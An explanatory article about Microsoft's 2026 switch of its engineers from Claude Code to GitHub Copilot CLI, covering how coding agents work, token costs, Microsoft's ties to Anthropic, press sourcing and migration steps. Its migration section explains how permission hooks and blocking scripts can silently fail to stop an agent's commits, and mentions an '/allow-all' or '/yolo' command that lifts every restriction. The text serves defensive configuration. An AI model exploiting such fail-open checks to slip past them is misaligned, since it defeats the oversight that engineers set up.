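# Microsoft's 2026 move of its engineers from Claude Code to GitHub Copilot CLI

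## Claude Code, Copilot CLI and Microsoft's dealings with Anthropic

In December 2025 Microsoft began giving thousands of its employees Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic. In May 2026 The Verge reported that Microsoft was cancelling most of the Claude Code licences by 30 June and moving its engineers to GitHub Copilot CLI, a similar tool from its subsidiary GitHub. Microsoft remained an investor in Anthropic and continued to sell Anthropic's AI models to its customers.

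Both tools are coding agents, programs that use a language model to read, edit, run and test code over many steps with little supervision. Engineers use them through a command-line interface (CLI), typing in a terminal window rather than a code editor. Anthropic opened Claude Code to the public in May 2025. By February 2026 the product's annualised revenue was above $2.5 billion, more than double the figure at the start of the year, according to a company statement quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026). GitHub released Copilot CLI as a public preview in September 2025.

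### What a coding agent does with one bug

Anthropic's developer documentation works through an example in which an engineer asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. The program sends the model this request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, such as reading a file or running a command. A language model can only produce text, so its first reply is a request for the program to run the tests. The program runs them and sends back the output, which shows three failures. The model then requests auth.ts and its test file, and the program returns their contents. Next, the model requests a change to auth.ts and another test run, and this time all three tests pass. The model's last reply gives the engineer a one-line account of the fix and contains no tool request, which ends the loop. Anthropic calls each pass through the loop a turn, and this job took four.

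How much of this the engineer sees depends on the settings. Copilot CLI can stop for approval before it uses a tool that changes or executes files. The user can then approve that one use, approve the tool for the whole session, or refuse and explain what to do differently. In autopilot mode, the agent continues without stopping for approval. Claude Code has a similar range of permission settings.

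An engineer, or the agent on request, submits a working fix as a pull request, which is a proposed set of code changes for colleagues to review. Once they are satisfied, someone merges it into the product's code. Copilot CLI has a built-in connection to GitHub's website, where much of this review happens, and lets the engineer merge a pull request from the terminal. According to GitHub, the tool's "/delegate" command hands a job to a background agent, which opens the pull request.

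### Where the tokens go

Companies that sell access to models charge for both input and output tokens, which are small units of text, often a word or part of one. With coding agents, input tokens add far more to the bill than a newcomer would guess. Willison explains in *How coding agents work* that a model keeps no memory from one call to the next, so the program has to resend the entire conversation each time. In the auth.ts case, the second call carries the original request, the instructions, the list of tools and the test output. The third carries all of that plus the text of two files.

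If the first call sends *S* tokens and each turn adds *a* tokens to the conversation, a job of *n* turns sends *nS* + *a* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens in total. The second term grows with the square of the number of turns. With invented figures of 10,000 tokens in the first call and 2,000 more at each turn, four turns send 52,000 tokens and forty turns send 1.96 million, nearly 38 times as many.

Two things reduce this cost. Model companies charge a much lower rate for cached input, which is text they have recently processed and stored. Claude Code and Copilot CLI also replace the older part of a conversation with a summary when the conversation approaches the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in a session may be lost when this happens.

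Even so, re-read text is the largest cost. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 500 real software problems, using eight models and four attempts per problem. On average, these jobs used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation with a chatbot about code. The paper also divides the work into phases for one model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Exploring the code took 30% of the rounds, fixing it 34% and testing the fix 17%, while setup and finishing took the rest. In every phase, cached input accounted for the most tokens and the most money, although it has the lowest price per token. *SWE-Pruner* (2026), which used the same model in a different agent, attributes 76.1% of token use to reading operations.

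Those were benchmark problems, with nobody interrupting or changing the request halfway through, but the pattern holds at work too. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) followed 404 engineers at JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, for five weeks. The median call sent a model about 400 times as many tokens as came back.

The cost of a job is also very hard to predict. When Bai and colleagues ran the same model on the same problem four times, the most expensive attempt typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases thirty times as many. The expensive attempts were not reliably better, and in them the model tended to open and edit the same files repeatedly. An employer that provides such a tool will therefore get a bill that depends on how people use it and, to some extent, on chance.

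### The harness and the model

The software around the model is called a harness. It supplies the tools, permissions, memory and instructions, and it runs the loop that the auth.ts example followed. Anthropic writes in its glossary that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." Copilot CLI is also a harness. Claude Code normally runs on Claude models, while Copilot CLI offers models from several companies and has included Anthropic's from the start.

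Copilot CLI ran on Claude by default. When GitHub released the preview in September 2025, Willison (2025) described the tool as having "the same basic shape as Claude Code" and noted that it used Claude Sonnet 4 unless the user switched to OpenAI's GPT-5. About a week later, GitHub (2025) added Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a "/model" command for changing models. In February 2026, the tool's introductory file still listed a Claude model, Sonnet 4.5, as the default. At the general release that month, GitHub (2026) offered Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 alongside models from OpenAI and Google, and users could switch between them mid-session.

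By April, GitHub (2026) had introduced an optional setting that automatically picks a model for each user from a changing list, which then included two OpenAI models and two Claude models. That month, GitHub (2026) was also offering Anthropic's coding agent on its website as part of a Copilot subscription, with a choice of four Claude models.

An engineer who had to give up Claude Code in 2026 could still use Claude, sometimes the same version, through Copilot CLI if Microsoft's settings allowed it. GitHub decides which models Copilot CLI offers, and a company's administrators decide which of those its staff can use.

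Anthropic told developers in November 2025 that they could also run Claude Code, its own harness, with Claude models hosted on Microsoft's computers. The models are available through Microsoft Foundry, a service that rents AI models to businesses. A company can thus depend on Anthropic's tool or on its models, and can stop using one while keeping the other.

The harness and the model both affect cost. Agarwal and colleagues cite a comparison in which the price of a finished, merged feature varied about 2.5-fold between harnesses running the same model. Bai and colleagues kept the harness fixed and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. If Microsoft's costs fell after the switch, the reason might be the new harness, a different mix of models, or less use.

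### How the tools reached Microsoft's staff

Microsoft's engineers were using Anthropic's models before they had Claude Code. Tom Warren of The Verge reported in a January 2026 newsletter, reproduced in Digitpatrox's *Claude Code is suddenly everywhere inside Microsoft*, that Microsoft's developer division adopted Claude Sonnet 4 in June 2025. Some months later, he wrote, the company began to favour that model for paying users of GitHub Copilot, the family of AI programming products that includes Copilot CLI.

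*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, by the Microsoft researchers Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), describes a managed programme that gave certain divisions and individuals access to Claude Code from late 2025. The list of people with access changed as the programme went on. Press accounts say access opened in December. In mid-January 2026, Microsoft asked staff in Experiences + Devices, the division whose products include Windows, Microsoft 365, Outlook, Teams and Surface, to install Claude Code. CoreAI, an engineering group, had already been testing it for some months. Microsoft also approved it for use on all the code of its Business and Industry Copilot teams.

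Warren reported that the invitation extended to designers and project managers, including people who had never written code, and that Microsoft was encouraging them to try out ideas by building prototypes. Software engineers were asked to use both Claude Code and GitHub Copilot and give feedback comparing them. Frank Shaw, Microsoft's head of communications, told Warren that companies "regularly test and trial competing products" to understand the market. By Shaw's account, the rollout was a trial from the beginning, though an unusually large one, with thousands of participants working on the company's most important products. Warren interpreted it as a sign that Microsoft had more confidence in Anthropic's tools than in its own.

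Murphy-Hill and colleagues use 5 January 2026 as the start of the rollout because wide internal use of both tools began around then. Copilot CLI was still unfinished, and Microsoft staff had early access through a preview programme. GitHub released it to all Copilot subscribers on 25 February.

Engineers had uneven access to the two tools, which affects how much anyone can learn from comparing them. Any Microsoft software engineer could try Copilot CLI, but Claude Code was open only to two large divisions and to individual licence holders elsewhere. A count of users would therefore favour Copilot CLI even if every engineer who could use both had preferred Claude Code. The command-line agent was new in early 2026, but Microsoft had offered GitHub Copilot inside code editors for several years, and it told Warren in 2025 that 91% of its engineering teams used it.

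### Microsoft as Anthropic's customer, backer, supplier and rival

The Claude Code programme opened within weeks of a much larger deal between Microsoft, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia, announced on 18 November 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). According to Microsoft, Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and to contract for up to one gigawatt more. Microsoft committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion.

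Anthropic's promised spending on Azure is six times the maximum Microsoft promised to invest in Anthropic. Judging by these sums, Microsoft has more to gain from selling cloud services to Anthropic than from investing in it.

Microsoft also resells Anthropic's models. Under the agreement, businesses could rent the leading ones through Foundry, including Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. According to Warren, Microsoft let its salespeople count sales of Anthropic's models towards their Azure targets, an incentive it normally reserved for its own products and OpenAI's models. Axios reported in *Anthropic lands $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia* (2025) that the deal made Claude the only leading model sold on all three big clouds (Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's).

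Microsoft also buys Claude, both for its employees and for the products it sells. Warren cited a report by The Information that Microsoft had become one of Anthropic's top customers. In the November agreement, about six months before it told engineers to move to Copilot CLI, Microsoft publicly committed to keep Claude available across its Copilot products, including GitHub Copilot. The Fortune article *Microsoft reports are exposing AI's real cost problem* (Angelo, 2026), relying on The Verge, noted that cancelling Claude Code licences did not change the Foundry deal, the investment or the Azure commitment.

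The two companies also compete for office workers. In January 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, which is the main market for Microsoft 365. Microsoft's shares had fallen more than 14% since that launch when Kahn (2026), in *Microsoft unveils Copilot Cowork agents built on Anthropic's AI*, reported in March on Microsoft's response, Copilot Cowork, which it built with Anthropic's help. Copilot Cowork runs on Claude and uses the same harness as Claude Cowork, with Microsoft adding its own cloud hosting, data protection and links to a customer's email and files. Microsoft also extended Claude to the whole of Copilot Chat, its workplace chatbot. Microsoft was willing to build on a rival's harness as well as its model two months before the reports about Claude Code, which makes it hard to read the later decision as a general retreat from Anthropic.

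Microsoft's main AI partner was still OpenAI, whose models it had used for all its early Copilot products. Technology Record's *Microsoft, NVIDIA and Anthropic reveal major AI partnerships* quoted Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as saying in November that OpenAI "remains a critical partnership". In January, Shaw called OpenAI the company's primary supplier of leading models. By March, though, Microsoft was promoting freedom of choice to customers. "Every 60 days at least, there's a new king of the hill," Jared Spataro, who runs marketing for its workplace AI, told Kahn. He argued that customers wanted one platform so that they would not have to change vendors each time.

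## What the reports of May 2026 said and how they were sourced

Microsoft told its staff about the move before the press found out. Murphy-Hill and colleagues, the Microsoft researchers who studied the rollout, write that shortly after 29 April 2026 the company announced internally that most engineers would lose their Claude Code licences in about a month and should move to Copilot CLI. The researchers ended their data on 29 April because engineers who were later told to switch would have looked like engineers who chose to.

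The news became public on 14 May, when Tom Warren published *Microsoft starts canceling Claude Code licenses* (2026) in The Verge. Warren, who had also reported the rollout in January, wrote, citing unnamed sources, that Claude Code had proved very popular inside Microsoft, "Perhaps a little too popular", and that the company was cancelling most of the licences. He also quoted an internal memo by Rajesh Jha, executive vice president of Experiences + Devices.

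Other outlets repeated the story within a day, including TechRadar, in *Microsoft may discontinue Claude Code internally*, and Windows Central, in *Microsoft cancels Claude Code licenses, shifting developers to GitHub Copilot CLI*. On 22 May, Angelo wrote about it in Fortune as an example of the rising cost of AI. On 28 May, The Information reported that Microsoft would present its own coding model the following week, and Reuters summarised that report the same day. The coding model was separate news from a different source, but its timing, two weeks after Warren's article, made the cancelled licences look like part of a larger plan.

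### Jha's memo

The only known explanation from a Microsoft executive is Jha's memo, which the public knows through the passages The Verge quoted. Jha wrote that Microsoft had offered both tools in the previous months to learn quickly, to "benchmark the tools in real engineering workflows" and to find out what best supported its teams. Microsoft's head of communications had likewise told Warren in January that the rollout was a trial of a competing product.

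Jha credited Claude Code for its part in the learning. He wrote that Copilot CLI had given Microsoft something especially important, "a product we can help shape directly with GitHub". He said Microsoft could shape it to fit the company's repositories (where each product's code is stored), ways of working, security expectations and engineering needs. He also wrote of shared accountability, and Microsoft asked engineers to report the bugs they found in Copilot CLI. This request follows from his argument, because GitHub can adapt the tool to Microsoft's needs only if the company's engineers report where it fails them.

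In the quoted passages, Jha's argument for Copilot CLI is about control. If a team working on Windows needs the agent to ask for permission in a different way, Microsoft can have its subsidiary GitHub make the change. With Claude Code it would have to ask Anthropic, which has many other customers to consider. The passages give no results from the benchmarking, and Jha does not claim there that Copilot CLI wrote better code, finished more jobs or cost less, or that engineers liked it more. Control is a respectable reason for choosing a tool, but it doesn't depend on which tool performed better.

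In *Microsoft's quiet Claude Code retreat and the real cost of enterprise AI*, The Next Web objects that Microsoft could have given the same explanation at any point in the previous six months. It concludes that something else must have changed, and that it was the cost of Claude Code. The objection leaves out that Copilot CLI was still a preview until late February. Whatever Claude Code cost, a division that wanted all its engineers on Microsoft's own command-line agent had a much better option in May than in December.

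### Who had to move, and by when

The deadline in The Verge's report applied to Experiences + Devices. According to Windows Central's summary, teams there were to move their work to Copilot CLI over the next few weeks and stop using Claude Code by the end of June. TechRadar gave the date as 30 June, just under seven weeks after Warren's article.

The researchers' version differs in two ways. An announcement in the first days of May with "about a month" to go would mean an end date in early June, some weeks before The Verge's. The researchers also refer to "most engineers" without naming a division.

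The difference in scope is the easier one to explain, because "most engineers" probably means most of those who had a Claude Code licence. Press accounts put the number of people with access in the thousands, while Holmes and Mann, in *How Microsoft, Meta, xAI Get AI Training Data From Their Employees*, put the number of software engineers at Microsoft at roughly 100,000. Murphy-Hill and colleagues report that two large divisions had broad access but do not name them. If Experiences + Devices was one of the two, the internal announcement may have reached well beyond the group that Warren described.

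The dates are harder to reconcile. Microsoft may have announced the move closer to mid-May, in which case the researchers rounded six or seven weeks down to a month. It may also have sent more than one notice, with an earlier date for some groups than for Experiences + Devices. CoreAI and the Business and Industry Copilot teams also had Claude Code, and the May coverage gives no deadline for either. The 30 June date is reasonably well supported for Experiences + Devices, but there is no support for applying it to the rest of the company.

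Warren and the researchers both wrote "most", which implies that some people kept Claude Code, but neither said who. They might include engineers who test GitHub's product against its rivals, though this is a guess. Angelo and The Next Web both wrote that Microsoft was cancelling "direct" licences. The word may matter because Claude Code can also run on models rented through Foundry, so cancelling subscriptions bought from Anthropic would not by itself make the program unusable. No report describes a Microsoft team that kept using Claude Code through Foundry.

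Microsoft had included designers and project managers when it opened access to Claude Code in December, and they presumably held some of the licences. The retellings describe engineers and developers moving to Copilot CLI, but they do not mention separate arrangements for colleagues who had used Claude Code to build prototypes.

The Decoder reported in *Microsoft pulls Claude Code licenses* that Anthropic's models would remain available in Copilot CLI, in Microsoft 365 apps and through the Foundry deal, so the reported decision concerned the coding tool rather than the models.

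### Three motives and where each came from

The coverage gives three explanations for the switch: a single common tool, lower costs and less reliance on outside suppliers. These explanations come from different sources and are not equally reliable.

The official reason for the move, given in Jha's memo, is to have engineers use a common tool. The Decoder called this strategic consolidation, and The Next Web called it toolchain unification, a toolchain being the set of programs engineers use to build software. A division with one command-line agent has only one set of permissions to check and one list of bugs to fix. The memo is good evidence of what Microsoft's management told its own engineers, but weaker evidence of whether management had other reasons, because an executive who is taking away a popular tool will naturally prefer to talk about the merits of its replacement.

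According to The Decoder, Warren's unnamed sources said money was also a factor, because Microsoft's financial year ends on 30 June and cancelling the licences would lower operating expenses at the start of the new one. None of the May reports gives a figure for what Microsoft was paying for Claude Code or expected to save.

The argument about cost has relied heavily on the date, probably too heavily. Cancelling a licence on the last day of a financial year brings almost all of the saving in the next year, so the deadline is consistent with Microsoft wanting a smaller budget from July. It is also consistent with Microsoft having decided to switch for other reasons and choosing the date because budgets start and stop then anyway. The switch also wouldn't save the whole cost of Claude Code, because engineers who do the same work in Copilot CLI still use tokens. Stronger evidence that Microsoft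 was worried about its AI spending appeared in August, when an internal email about token budgets leaked.

The idea that Microsoft wanted to rely less on outside suppliers comes from news coverage in late May. The Information, citing one person with direct knowledge of the plans, reported that the new coding model was meant to make GitHub Copilot more competitive after Claude Code and Cursor, a rival coding tool, had reduced its early lead. Reuters added that Microsoft was preparing for a future independent of OpenAI. By 22 June, The Jerusalem Post had applied the idea to Anthropic in the headline *Microsoft reduces its reliance on Claude*.

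Microsoft did not publicly give this as a reason for the switch. It declined to comment on the report about the coding model, and Reuters described independence from OpenAI, whereas the licences were for an Anthropic product. Jha's remark about a product that Microsoft can shape comes closest to giving this reason, but he was writing about the harness. Microsoft also left Claude available in Copilot CLI, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to stop depending on Anthropic's models, unless it meant to replace them there later.

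Warren had his own explanation, which is often overlooked. In a passage quoted by Windows Central, he wrote that Claude Code had "undermined" Copilot CLI. GitHub was trying to sell a command-line agent while engineers at its parent company reportedly preferred a competitor's, which would have been awkward even if Claude Code had been free. Their preference would also have deprived GitHub of thousands of demanding users, whose complaints Jha hoped would improve the product. This motive fits the memo better than cost does, though Warren offered it as his own reading and did not attribute it to Microsoft.

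Warren's phrase "a little too popular" also takes on a different meaning in Fortune. In The Verge, Warren presented Claude Code's popularity as a problem for Copilot CLI. Angelo repeated the phrase in a Fortune article about AI budgets, then wrote that the scale of use was prompting Microsoft to reverse course. A Fortune reader would conclude that Claude Code had become too expensive, rather than too strong a competitor.

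### One article and its retellings

The dozen or so articles about the cancellation agree with one another, but their agreement adds very little evidence because they share a source, The Verge. The Decoder lists The Verge at the foot of its piece, TechRadar quotes Jha "via The Verge", and Angelo credits The Verge for both the cancellation and what it left unchanged. The Next Web credits The Verge and also cites Windows Central "and other outlets", which were repeating The Verge's report. None of these outlets claims to have spoken to anyone at Microsoft about the licences or to have seen the memo.

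Some outlets also introduced errors when they repeated the story. Windows Central wrote that Jha made his remarks while "speaking to The Verge", but they came from the memo, which was addressed to staff and reached the press without Microsoft publishing it. The error made an internal message look like a public statement by a senior executive. The Next Web described the consolidation argument as the version that Microsoft "has briefed", which also suggests that the company was explaining itself to reporters.

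Outlets strengthened the claim about cost more than any other. The Decoder wrote in the body of its article that finances "also factor in", but in a subheading above it described savings as "driving the decision". The Next Web wrote that the reason was "not strategy, but the bill". It ended with an unsourced scene in which someone in a Microsoft conference room compares a Claude Code invoice with the plans for Copilot CLI. Its figures came from Uber, as it correctly stated. The Jerusalem Post, in an article written with the financial site TradingView, stated as fact that Microsoft removed Claude Code because engineers used it too much. It also included Uber's spending per engineer in its account of Microsoft without naming Uber as the source.

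Unnamed people had given cost as a contributing motive. Less than six weeks later it was being treated as the established cause, although no new evidence about Microsoft had come out. Cost may still have been the main reason, but the May articles are a poor basis for believing so, and counting them makes the case look stronger than it is.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues provide a much more useful check. All three work at Microsoft, and they describe the internal announcement without citing a press report for it. They back up the core of Warren's account, that Microsoft decided to end most Claude Code licences and told the engineers concerned to use Copilot CLI. They also write that Claude Code use after the announcement would fall "for policy reasons rather than engineer preference", which rules out that Microsoft was only cancelling licences nobody used. They don't give the reasons for the policy,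 and they mention neither Jha nor the end of June.

In their paper, the three researchers explain where their data stop. This is the nearest thing to an acknowledgement from Microsoft, but it is not a company statement. TechRadar noted on 15 May that Microsoft had not publicly explained its decision. A week later the company gave Angelo no comment, and Anthropic did not immediately respond to him. Microsoft had discussed the start of the trial publicly in January, when its head of communications answered Warren's questions about the rollout on the record, but the company's only account of the trial's end is in a leaked memo.

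These sources make it very likely that the decision was real and covered most of the people with licences. Warren is the only source for the 30 June deadline. He is well placed, his report names an executive and a division, and nothing published since contradicts the date he gave for that division.

### After 30 June

There is little evidence on whether Microsoft met the deadline. Murphy-Hill and colleagues refer to weeks in which engineers were moving off Claude Code, so the transition did begin, but their usage records end on 29 April. Microsoft has not published similar records for July, which would show how many people in Experiences + Devices were still opening Claude Code.

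The subject came up again in August, after the news site 404 Media reported on the Microsoft executive Jay Parikh's leaked email about token budgets. The Next Web's *Microsoft tells employees to stop tokenmaxxing, sets division-level AI budgets* (2026) said that Microsoft had "quietly cancelled" most of the division's licences in May. The article treats the plan as already carried out that month, when engineers still had until the end of June, and gives no new source for the change. TechRadar's *Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for* was more careful, describing the cancellation as reported in May with a June deadline.

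In October, The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic's Claude* reported that Microsoft was working to cut its employees' use of Claude. Staff were evidently still using Anthropic's models more than three months after the deadline. They could have been doing so through Copilot CLI, as the May reports said they could, so Microsoft may have met the deadline. Kanchwala's *Microsoft, Meta Push Staff Away From Anthropic's Claude To In-House AI Tool* relayed The Information's finding that Microsoft had cut its planned spending on Anthropic's technology by a third. Ending the Claude Code licences could account for some of that cut, as could cheaper models or tighter budgets.

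According to the same report, the number of people using Claude Code at Meta had fallen from about 60,000 to 30,000. A similar count for Experiences + Devices would settle whether the licences ended on time, but Kanchwala's summary gives only the spending cut for Microsoft.

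## What engineers had to change when they moved to Copilot CLI

By May 2026 some Microsoft teams had used Claude Code for about five months, long enough to set up written instructions, links to other systems, permission rules and scripts for it. The official documentation and release notes for the two products are a good guide to what it takes to move all this to Copilot CLI, but they don't record what each Microsoft team did.

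Switching to Copilot CLI for an afternoon was easy. In *Your Entire Engineering Floor Just Stopped Coding*, a March 2026 post on Microsoft's developer blog, an employee described a friend whose Claude Code session had slowed to more than four minutes per step. The friend opened Copilot CLI in another tab, where it picked up the same instructions, and got an answer from GPT-5.4 in three seconds. The writer recommended keeping both tools because they reach their models by different routes and are unlikely to fail together. Two months later, Microsoft decided to move most of its Claude Code users to Copilot CLI.

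A permanent move takes more work, and the amount varies from one part of the setup to another.

| Part of the setup | What it does | Moving it in May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Project instruction file | Tells the model about the code and the team's rules | Carried over if it was in the repository's top folder |
| Connections to outside tools | Let the agent use other systems, such as an issue tracker | Same connection, but the entry sometimes needed copying |
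| Permission rules | Decide which actions need a person's approval | Needed rewriting |
| Skills | Give the agent written procedures for recurring jobs | Project skills carried over; personal ones needed copying |
| Hooks | Run a script at a set moment, such as before a command | Often loaded unchanged, but scripts that block actions could need rewriting |
| Sub-agents | Do side jobs for the main agent | Instructions carried over; the file's header could need rewriting |
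| Saved sessions and memory | Keep past conversations and notes | No documented way to import them |
| Choice of model | Sets which model does the work, and how | Claude stayed available where Microsoft allowed it; options needed setting again |

### Instructions, skills and sub-agents

Claude Code's instruction file, CLAUDE.md, is a plain-text file in which a team explains things like how to build the product and which folders to leave alone. Copilot CLI also reads it, but in April GitHub still required the file to be in the repository's top folder. According to Microsoft's post, Copilot CLI also ignored Claude-specific lines without warning, including those that import text from another file. A large repository may have a separate instruction file for each component, and at that time Copilot CLI would have ignored most of them without showing an error.

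By July, GitHub had fixed both problems, and Copilot CLI looked for CLAUDE.md in subfolders and followed imports. GitHub made these changes sometime after the April documentation, so people who moved in May may not have had them.

Copilot CLI also combines every instruction file it finds, including its own copilot-instructions.md and the vendor-neutral AGENTS.md. GitHub sets no general order of priority among them, so a team that had kept different files for different tools could give the model contradictory instructions. The "/instructions" command lists the files in use and lets the engineer turn off individual ones.

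Skills were easier to move. A skill is a folder containing a written procedure, such as how to deploy a product, which the agent loads when a task needs it. Copilot CLI reads skills from the same project folder as Claude Code, and according to Microsoft's post, they worked identically in both. But on 24 April, three weeks before the news of the licences broke, GitHub stopped Copilot CLI from loading skills, commands and agents from a user's personal Claude folder, so anyone who kept them there had to copy them across.

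Some engineers probably used the move to tidy up their setups. Dev Leader's *GitHub Copilot CLI Custom Agents and Skills* (2026) recommends putting lasting rules in the instruction file, repeatable procedures in a skill, and specialist roles in a custom agent. It also recommends starting with the smallest of these that solves the problem.

A custom agent usually works as a sub-agent. The main agent gives it a side job, such as reviewing a change, and it works in a separate conversation so that its reading doesn't fill up the main one. In March, Claude Code and Copilot CLI used different folders and headers for agent files, though the instructions inside could be the same. Microsoft's post describes converting the files with a short script. By mid-June, Copilot CLI also found agents in a project's Claude folder.

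From 23 May, Copilot CLI's general-purpose sub-agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 when available. Three weeks later, GitHub added a setting for choosing the sub-agents' model. Until then, an engineer who had picked Claude for a session could have been using OpenAI's models for some of the work without noticing.

### Connections and permissions

Both harnesses connect to other systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A small program called an MCP server links the agent to, for example, an issue tracker, where a team records bugs and requests. At the start of a session, the harness gets a list of the server's available actions, such as reading an issue or adding a comment, and adds them to the model's list of tools. When the model calls one of these tools, the harness passes the call to the server. Since both harnesses use the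 same protocol, the server doesn't have to change.

The engineer does have to tell Copilot CLI where the server is. Microsoft's March post recommended putting this in devcontainer.json, but GitHub dropped support for MCP settings in that file on 9 April, about two weeks later. From then on, a project's entry had to be in .mcp.json. Repositories that already used an .mcp.json file didn't need a new one. A team that followed Microsoft's post in May would have been unable to reach its issue tracker from Copilot CLI.

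Copilot CLI has a built-in connection to GitHub, but this is less useful to teams with code on Azure DevOps, Microsoft's older service for hosting code and tracking work. Microsoft has been moving thousands of its own repositories from Azure DevOps to GitHub. In May, Copilot CLI began turning off its GitHub connection when it detected an Azure DevOps repository, and from 1 June it kept only that connection's web search. Teams that had not yet moved their code would still need a separate MCP server for their issues.

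Permission rules needed more care. Claude Code keeps them in a settings file, while Copilot CLI accepts them as options when it starts. GitHub (2025) gives patterns such as "shell(npm run test:*)", which covers commands that run a project's tests. GitHub's hooks reference describes how Copilot CLI reads hooks from Claude Code's project settings file, but there is no similar statement about permission rules. Engineers should therefore rewrite them, starting with prohibitions, because a missing approval rule only causes a few extra prompts, while a missing prohibition may go unnoticed until the agent does the forbidden thing.

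Copilot CLI also has a command that lifts every restriction at once, which GitHub lists as "/allow-all" or "/yolo". On 28 May GitHub added a setting to block this command, and a week later it extended the setting to the equivalent start-up options.

### Moving one repository

Suppose a team moves the repository containing auth.ts, the file with the failing tests, to Copilot CLI in late May. The repository has a CLAUDE.md file in its top folder, an MCP connection to an issue tracker, and a rule that the tests must run before each commit. A commit is a saved set of changes in Git, the program that records the code's history.

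The engineer installs Copilot CLI, signs in with a GitHub account, opens the repository and confirms that the folder is safe to use. The "/env" command then shows what the program has loaded. CLAUDE.md should be on the list, and it needs no further work unless it imports other files. If the issue tracker is missing, the engineer copies its entry into .mcp.json, signs in to the tracker if required, and tests the connection by asking the agent to read a known issue.

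A rule that tests must pass before each commit can be easy or hard to move, depending on where the team put it. A sentence in CLAUDE.md moves with the file, but the model may not follow it, as could happen in Claude Code. A Git pre-commit script doesn't need to move, because Git runs it whichever agent makes the commit. A Claude Code hook is harder to move. It checks each command before the agent runs it and, when the command is a commit, runs the tests and blocks the commit if any fail.

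This hook can load correctly in Copilot CLI and still fail to block anything. In May, Copilot CLI read hooks from a project's Claude settings file and accepted Claude Code's event names and nesting.

In Claude Code, a script can block a command by finishing with exit code 2, a number that programs use to report how they ended. According to GitHub's hooks page as of 18 May, the same code in Copilot CLI only produced a warning, and the commit went ahead. To stop it, the script has to print a decision in this form:

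```json
{"permissionDecision": "deny",
 "permissionDecisionReason": "Two tests failed in auth.test.ts"}
```

The harness passes the reason to the model, which can fix the code and try again.

Slow tests were another risk. Copilot CLI gave a hook 30 seconds by default, and in May a hook that timed out did not block the action. If the tests took two minutes, the rule had no effect until someone raised the limit. Tool names could also cause trouble, especially in a division that makes Windows. Copilot CLI calls the tool that runs commands "bash" on Mac and Linux but "powershell" on Windows, so a hook restricted to "bash" would miss commits made on a Windows computer.

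GitHub made such hooks safer over the next few weeks. A release on 18 May fixed a fault that affected hooks when a sub-agent used a tool. From 1 June, an error in a hook of this kind blocked the action instead of letting it through, although GitHub did not specify in its one-line description whether this included exit code 2 or timeouts. On 13 June, GitHub fixed hooks in plugins written for Claude Code, which had not run correctly when they used Claude's tool names. Engineers should finish by breaking a test on purpose and asking the agent to commit, because a hook that does nothing looks the same as a working one until a bad commit gets through.

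### Old conversations and new model settings

Claude Code and Copilot CLI store sessions and memory in separate folders, and neither product's documentation describes a way to import them from the other. An engineer who switches keeps the code but starts Copilot CLI without the conversation that produced it. Before the licence ended, an engineer in the middle of a long job could ask Claude Code to write a file describing what it had tried and what remained, then give that file to Copilot CLI. The engineer could also copy notes from Claude Code's memory into CLAUDE.md.

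Claude models were the easiest part to keep, and GitHub continued to add new ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May and Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. But the same model could behave differently depending on its settings. Since 24 April, Copilot CLI had run Claude Opus 4.6 at medium reasoning effort by default, which limits how much the model works through a problem before it answers. GitHub added the highest effort level for Anthropic's models on 5 June. From 23 May, users could also choose between a context window of about 200,000 tokens and one of a million. With the smaller window, the program summarises a long conversation sooner. An engineer who thought Claude had become worse after the move had reason to check these settings before blaming Copilot CLI itself.

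### What GitHub changed after May

Warren reported in The Verge that Copilot CLI still had gaps compared with Claude Code, but he did not list them. The hook and instruction-file problems are good candidates, since GitHub documented and then fixed them. GitHub also closed gaps in security and in undoing mistakes.

In May, a single setting could turn off all of a repository's hooks, which made them a weak way to enforce company rules. By 25 June GitHub had added policy hooks, which apply to a whole machine and run before all other hooks. The setting cannot turn them off, according to GitHub's August documentation. In September GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot CLI supported content exclusions, which stop the agent from sending chosen files to a model. Release notes from April and June already mention content exclusions, so the September change probably extended partial support.

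Undoing the agent's work originally required Git. GitHub began testing a version without that requirement in mid-June. In August, GitHub (2026) described a "/rewind" command that restores the conversation and the files Copilot changed while keeping the user's later edits.

Some changes were plainly for people coming from Claude Code. GitHub gave one keyboard shortcut the same function it has in Claude Code, and in June it added "/branch" as another name for its "/fork" command, explaining that this matched Claude Code's naming. GitHub also made it easier to share a setup between tools. In August GitHub (2026) released Agent Plugins 1.0, a format for packaging additions so that they work in any compatible agent, which would make it easier to switch tools in the future, including away from Copilot.

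On 13 June GitHub changed how the agent runs commands, and the agent could no longer respond to programs that prompt for input while running. A team whose set-up scripts prompt for confirmation would have had to rewrite them.

Jha's memo described Copilot CLI as a product Microsoft could help shape, and many of the changes would have suited Microsoft. Besides the Azure DevOps work, GitHub repaired many problems on Windows and, in early June, fixed a fault in starting MCP servers that share a sign-in system, giving Microsoft 365 as its example. The clearest sign of Microsoft's influence is the sandbox, which limits what the agent's commands can reach on a computer. Microsoft (2026) wrote after its Build conference in June that Copilot CLI had adopted the same sandboxing model as Microsoft Execution Containers, the company's own containment system.

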